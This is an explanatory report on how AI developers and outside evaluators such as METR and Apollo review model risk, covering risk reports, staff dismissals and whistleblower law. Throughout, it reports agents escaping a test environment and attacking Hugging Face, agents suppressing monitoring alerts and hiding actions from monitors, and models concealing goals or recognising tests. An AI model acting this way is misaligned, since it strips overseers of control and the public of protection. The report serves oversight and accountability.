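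Both groups agreed that the risk was very low but doubted parts of the argument. METR listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues in the first version of its review. Anthropic revised the report in response, and METR's final review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues. METR thought none of these changed the conclusion.

Two of METR's three significant issues were that Opus 4 could have learned to leave misaligned goals out of its written reasoning, and that it might recognise a test without mentioning it. Either would make good behaviour during tests less reassuring, though METR considered serious hidden misalignment unlikely in a model this limited. The third issue was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or corrupting training data. That difficulty would depend on the company's own precautions.

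METR's most useful contribution came from asking Anthropic a follow-up question about its training. Safety researchers read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, to see what it is planning. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to write something more acceptable without changing its plans. Anthropic first told METR that training had put a negligible amount of this pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the amount might not have been negligible.

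Anthropic then revised parts of its report. In a passage quoted in *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, the company admits to "internal miscommunications" that became clear only after METR asked questions. It adds that working with METR sped up some changes in its practices. Bowman and colleagues say these include training changes that should make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

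The internal team had access to the same facts, so a lack of access can't explain why the miscommunication lasted until METR asked. Perhaps employees thought they already knew how their colleagues had trained the model, whereas an outsider had to ask. This is only one case, and nobody planted errors in the report, so it can't show which group caught a larger share of the errors.

METR also depended on Anthropic to investigate honestly and report what it found, even if the answer was embarrassing. METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's written answers, to check whether they gave the same account. By the time it published, it had interviewed one person and found no substantial inconsistencies. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into each model.

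The agreement between the two reviews is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic gave METR a draft of the internal review soon after METR started work. This made METR's review a little like a check by a nurse who has already seen a colleague's answer. Anthropic could have avoided this by withholding the draft until METR had recorded its own first judgement. Anthropic has continued to use outside review, and METR (2026) has since assessed the company's report on Claude Opus 4.6.

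### What insiders gain and lose

Many employees of AI developers own part of the company, so they gain from a successful launch and lose from a disaster. An employee who weighed only her own gains and losses would accept more risk than the public would want, because her losses don't include the harm to everyone else.

Equity can also discourage employees from criticizing a developer after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of departing employees who refused to promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after the news site Vox reported them, and said it had never taken back anyone's equity.

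Launch dates put pressure on testing. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test models from months to days. OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient. Both could be true, but Bowman caught two of his three saboteurs by reading strange results, and faster tests wouldn't give people more time to do that.

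Companies can reply that insiders know the models best and have a strong incentive to avoid a disaster. The first point is persuasive, given how much access helped in the 2025 exercise. There is also good evidence that many employees take the danger seriously. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes posts by Mikita Balesni, then at OpenAI, and his colleague Jasmine Wang. Balesni put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10 per cent. Wang said that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the American government to control the pace of AI development, and guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at the leading developers. Managers who want authentic dissent can ask employees like these instead of assigning a devil's advocate.

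A company's strong interest in avoiding disaster doesn't reliably prevent one, as the corroded reactor at Davis-Besse showed. AI developers also compete directly with each other, unlike most electricity companies in the 1980s, so a company that delays a model may lose customers to one that doesn't.

Moore and his co-authors found that self-interest can also bias what people sincerely believe. OpenAI has described releasing AI broadly as one of the better ways to make it safe (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). That may be right, since society can prepare for a technology more easily once people have used it, but a company that sells AI would also like it to be true.

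Outsiders can't rely on a company's public commitment if they have no way to check it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and three co-authors scored 16 companies on promises they had made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was only a little over half. Most of the companies scored zero for protecting their models from theft. The scores were based on what companies had publicly disclosed, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would have lost marks.

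### When findings change a decision

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its most capable model. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, and a headline carried by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives the same reason. An internal team's warning can therefore affect a major decision, even at a company in a close race.

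It is harder to say how much the testers' authority mattered. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This gave OpenAI's leaders legal and political reasons to be careful with a model that exceeded its instructions. A year earlier, the same test result might have led only to a warning in the system card. There is also no public list of launches that went ahead despite testers' concerns, so nobody can calculate how often warnings succeed.

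The decision on Opus 4's safeguards is a more ordinary example. Anthropic released the model with stricter protections. Adding protections costs a company less than cancelling a release, so a safety team will probably get that response more often.

Older evidence from OpenAI is less encouraging. Jan Leike, who co-led its "superalignment" team, which worked on how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. This was one departing manager's view, and much at the company has changed since. But his complaint shows that managers can weaken a safety team without overruling it, by giving it too few resources.

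Anthropic's policy had committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

That argument could be correct, and a promise that a company won't keep under pressure does little good. But the change makes internal warnings less powerful. Under the old rule, a team could in principle make the case for a pause by showing that the safeguards were inadequate. Now somebody also has to decide how far ahead the company is, which depends on what its rivals are doing and not on whether the model is safe.

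### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that it knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that the attack on Hugging Face was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. According to ITPro, he described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

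OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem every major AI developer has found. He said OpenAI had worked extensively and openly on the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

The company disputes these allegations. If Bonta proves that OpenAI knew its test environment was unsafe and used it anyway, the failure would resemble the Challenger disaster, where people noticed the danger but the work continued. If the company didn't know, its safety staff missed something important, and more authority wouldn't have helped them.

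The suit may also affect what companies write down. Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Prosecutors should be able to use such admissions, but other developers may conclude that it is safer not to investigate or publish. The same problem with honest reporting arose in Edmondson's hospital units. A court could reduce this risk by being more lenient with companies that disclose problems promptly.

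### Three dismissals in October

Safety staff can report a problem only if they think it is safe to do so. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak, who all worked on safety or alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which examined internal records of the attack. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says a manager told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. He says he got no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual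 property. Wang warned that other employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be fired next.

OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with the researchers raising safety concerns. It says a thorough investigation found that the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, according to a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It also says there was a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their public letter. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company didn't give a more specific reason.

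Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. OpenAI has real secrets to protect, and an employee who is sincere about safety can still break a rule. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that in 2024 the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its superalignment safety team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on that team, for allegedly leaking information. These firings show that OpenAI has enforced its secrecy rules before, but not whether it did so fairly in either case.

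Whichever account is true, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking openly. Staff who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong can't be sure which conversations are safe, so the cautious ones will probably say less. CNBC (2026) quotes a post in which Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. This is second-hand evidence from someone in dispute with the company. An anonymous survey of the remaining safety staff, like the one Boeing ran among its certification employees, would be more informative.

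The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to distance itself from METR. So far it hasn't, and in November it signed agreements with METR and three other outside evaluators. Those evaluators will need employees who are willing to answer awkward questions. Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would protect the staff and the company's secrets.

### What the law protects

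The most directly relevant whistleblower law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who report a serious danger, but it covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

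Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally and send anyone who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This reverses the usual burden of proof, which at NASA fell on the people giving the warning.

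The act protects reports to the attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the authority to deal with the problem. It doesn't list outside evaluators or journalists. A researcher who reports a danger to an outside evaluator such as METR may therefore have less protection than one who reports it to the attorney general, even if METR is better able to understand it.

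When METR asked whether anyone had blown the whistle over the pilot risk report, Anthropic said it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage. Employees may have had nothing to report, or they may not have trusted the reporting channel. METR's interviews were a partial check, because an outsider could ask employees privately what they believed.

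## Outside reviewers of AI developers

Outside reviewers don't depend on the developer for a job, but they see only what it agrees to show them. Some AI companies have let a rival test their models, and some have let an outside organisation review a risk report. More recently, a few have hosted embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with continuing access to its systems.

### Rivals testing each other's models

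In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results that August. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that the tests would show how the models themselves behaved.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, willingness to help people do harm, and attempts to escape shutdown or supervision. The o3 model, which reasons at length before it answers, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's Claude models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than the Claude models to help with simulated misuse, such as making illegal drugs. Every model except o3, including Anthropic's, was too inclined to flatter.

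OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them. But OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. On questions that can lead a model to invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's models answered more of these questions but also invented facts more often.

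Both companies warned that these weren't exact comparisons, because each knew its own models better, and the tests used artificial situations. OpenAI also found that its automatic grader had misjudged some of the jailbreak attempts. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5, so some of the results were already about older models.

Unlike Gujarat's pollution auditors, a rival has its own income and a commercial reason to find faults. Anthropic's praise for o3 suggests that the company wasn't just trying to embarrass a competitor. But a company might go easy on a rival that will test the company's models next, and developers who train similar models in similar ways may miss the same problems. Neither company could make the other delay a release.

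Anthropic and OpenAI don't appear to have published a second exchange. Nuclear operators inspect one another regularly through INPO, but competing AI developers have no regular schedule for doing so. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of use, but said it would still allow access for safety testing.

### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

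METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, has since reviewed several more. The most critical of these reviews, published in May 2026, covered the part of Anthropic's February report about automated research. The worry there is that a model able to do researchers' jobs could make AI or weapons develop faster than people can respond.

Anthropic argued that the risk of such a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. The model scored too well on most of the company's older tests for those tests to rule out the danger. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

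The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Someone who put the chance at 1 per cent and someone who put it at 45 would have ticked the same box, so even a unanimous result couldn't show that the risk was very low. Staff also read at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether to rule out a higher danger level. METR thought this might have nudged them towards reassuring answers.

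Five of the 16 first chose a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify what they meant, and reported that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Because Anthropic followed up selectively with people whose answers implied more risk, it was more likely to catch answers that overstated the risk than answers that understated it. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

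One of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic still wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although 15 people had put the chance below 50 per cent and one had not answered. The missing answer matters a great deal to a claim that nobody disagreed, though it would hardly change an average.

METR also doubted that staff could judge the question well, whatever answers the survey offered. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, when they had taken 19 per cent longer. METR found a gap in the argument itself, too. If models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research, AI could still advance dangerously fast, even though no model had fully replaced a researcher.

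METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. METR says it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report. Its own tests of the model persuaded it, as did the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated research in a key field.

METR's March 2026 review of a separate report, on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, had reached a similar verdict. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several steps in the argument weak. It suspected that the model might have behaved well in some tests because it recognised them as tests, and it noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

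Both reviews relied partly on what had happened since the model's release. That is fair evidence about a model already on sale, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to release the next one. METR officially began its review of the research section on 6 March, after the launch, so its criticism couldn't have affected the decision to launch.

### What Anthropic changed

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements in late March and a draft review in April. By the end of April, METR expected Anthropic to clarify that one person had not answered the survey, so it wrote a second version of its review that dropped one significant and one minor issue. It still recommended that readers use the first version. The clarification would make the survey result accurate but not much stronger, because the vague answers and small sample would remain.

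As with the pilot report, METR learned about the problem from Anthropic's replies to its questions. A company that wanted to hide the missing answer could have given a vaguer reply. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its methods would not be robust to a developer that tried to game a review.

Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the May review. It didn't use the veto or remove anything. It had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if the review was never published.

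### One report on four companies

The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by the non-profit METR, examines how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it monitored them. METR then assessed whether these models could start a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission.

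METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. It expected that to change substantially within months. The report covered models in internal use, so it dealt with dangers that a review of a product on sale might miss.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. So readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. If companies with worse results were more likely to withdraw, the report would make the industry look safer than it was.

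METR is unusually open about its incentives. Its work depends on good relations with the companies, and it says this influenced both the silent exit option and how readily it challenged redactions. It stands by its main conclusions, but it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to them. Each omission may have been reasonable, but a reviewer who didn't need to be invited back might have made different choices.

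### Moving into the building

Until recently, most outside testers saw a model only when it was finished, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive or scheme against people, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model may do harm while the company is using it internally. Apollo says that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, and that tests of the final version could not have caught it. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and testers can't learn about those procedures by questioning the model.

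A small trial at OpenAI shows that a few outside reviewers with inside access can find flaws. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each had one researcher examine the company's system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents, which write and run code, to get round security limits and act with all of their users' permissions.

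OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes. A failure to check fixes also weakened the airport red teams. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. Under the agreement, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment in September 2026 and announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede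 a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share other information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This is a clear improvement on the May review, which Anthropic could have blocked.

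Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators on a middle tier would receive more information and could publish without approval, subject to redactions. So far METR is the only evaluator on the top tier.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The company wants evaluators to see this information and tell the public what they conclude.

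METR's first large report on Anthropic since the announcement shows how much the public has to take on trust. From 12 August to 29 October, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

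For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas in October it had described only narrow categories. The work began two months before the announcement, so the two sides may have agreed its terms earlier. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was redacted. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. METR warns that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

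In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it disagreed with the company about the early-warning threshold, which it thought those models might plausibly have crossed by then. Such a threshold is supposed to prompt action before the danger is serious, so a dispute about whether a model has crossed it matters even when both sides think the present risk is low.

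### OpenAI's terms

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each with a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on later models | Six people for four months; approved staff only |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and earning rewards | One training run; scope of a second assessment not yet agreed |
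| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The access is still substantial. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will be able to examine relevant code, training data and versions of models saved partway through training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions for the team, including whether training rewards models for subverting their controls and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. METR can choose what to look for within its one training run.

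OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but it has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). The same principle applies to redactions from Apollo's reports. This principle will be hard to enforce because embarrassing information about training will often also be commercially sensitive. Apollo can at least tell readers how a redaction limits its conclusions.

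OpenAI controls conversations more tightly. It selects the employees who may speak to Apollo, although Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if anyone else approaches the evaluators, OpenAI has to be involved before a substantive conversation. An engineer who suspects that her manager is hiding a fault therefore couldn't explain it to Apollo without the company knowing first.

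Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could prevent Apollo from publishing gossip or a misunderstanding, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether an awkward remark can be used as evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

Transluce will work on site at OpenAI from early December. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its public report can cover only released models, so readers may learn least about the newest and most capable systems. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to list every request for further access and say whether OpenAI granted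 it. Other evaluators could usefully do the same, because readers can then see where access was refused and be more suspicious there.

### Did OpenAI promise more?

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says the access it has isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

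Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. He is in dispute with OpenAI, but his claim is easy to check against the published terms, which support it on access. The terms don't show whether OpenAI is abandoning the pledge or starting small.

The assessments' limited scope may be a bigger problem than the missing Slack account. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, may partly fill this gap by examining how test results inform decisions to release a model. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope of METR's assessment was narrower than METR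 had proposed.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls too much of what the evaluators will investigate and has given each of them different terms. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Different terms can be reasonable, because studying the inside of a model requires different access from auditing tests. But they make it harder to tell whether a gap in a report reflects the evaluator's priorities or the company's restrictions.

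OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools. The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with a trial, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised so much more two months earlier.

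### Money, people and the next invitation

METR's *Featured Research* says the organisation accepts no compensation for its evaluations of companies' models, though companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have supplied free access and computing credits. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI will pay for computing and provide equipment and workspace. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially.

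Goodfire's position is less clear. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which makes it more like a specialist contractor than an auditor.

Refusing payment removes only part of the conflict of interest that Gujarat's auditors had, because AI developers still choose their evaluators. Even unpaid evaluators lose most of their ability to do the work if they lose access. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

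The company's influence can also be routine. In a September pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days to test the model. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all this at the top of the page, but readers can't see what the draft said.

Staffing limits how much reviewers can notice, even when they have good access. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell also criticised Anthropic's comparison of its scheme with bank supervision, since large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The comparison is also weak because bank examiners work for a regulator, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them.

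After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent a total of six days on site investigating OpenAI's agents. They had so much material that they used other AI agents for much of the reading, though they described these agents' judgement as significantly worse than a person's. Mother Jones reports that one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the output of these reading agents was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Larger teams would help, and so would a wider variety of reviewers. METR has now reviewed work at most of the leading American developers, so a danger that its methods miss could go unnoticed at all of them.

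Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a four-level scale for comparing such arrangements in a January 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing. The first level is an audit of particular systems over a limited period, and the fourth is continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. Brundage and his colleagues suggest the first level as a baseline for the industry and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Today's embedded evaluators have more access than earlier reviewers, but nobody has shown that they could catch a company determined to mislead them.

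No one has measured how many ordinary faults outside reviewers catch. A developer could find out by planting some, with one senior person keeping the list. It might give evaluators a risk report with a few false figures, or switch off monitoring on a small group of agents, and count how many of the faults they notice. The developer could also test its internal safety team on the same faults and compare the results to see how much the outside reviewers add.

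### Reviewers' power and the law

None of these evaluators can stop a release. Transluce comes closest to formal power, because it can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. The others depend mainly on publicity and the company's willingness to act. Anthropic's expected correction and OpenAI's repairs show that companies respond to specific, fixable faults. The published reviews don't include a case where an outsider's objection cancelled or delayed a launch.

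Most of the arrangements are also voluntary. OpenAI says its programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several developers signed in September 2026, but nobody can enforce that agreement in court. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing their models, but doesn't require them to use outside evaluators.

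Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their most powerful models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. An evaluator working for the Commission would therefore report to a body with the power to act on its findings, which METR and Apollo can't do under their agreements with developers.

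Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and California is to have a register of AI auditors. Annual audits would make it harder for a company to drop a reviewer after a bad report and not hire another. A register could help the public check who is doing the audits, and might let a regulator exclude auditors who file false reports.

Gujarat's audits were badly wrong despite similar safeguards, until reforms made the audits more honest. American states could copy those reforms by choosing each developer's auditor at random from the register, paying auditors from a fund that all developers contribute to, and having a second team repeat some of the tests.
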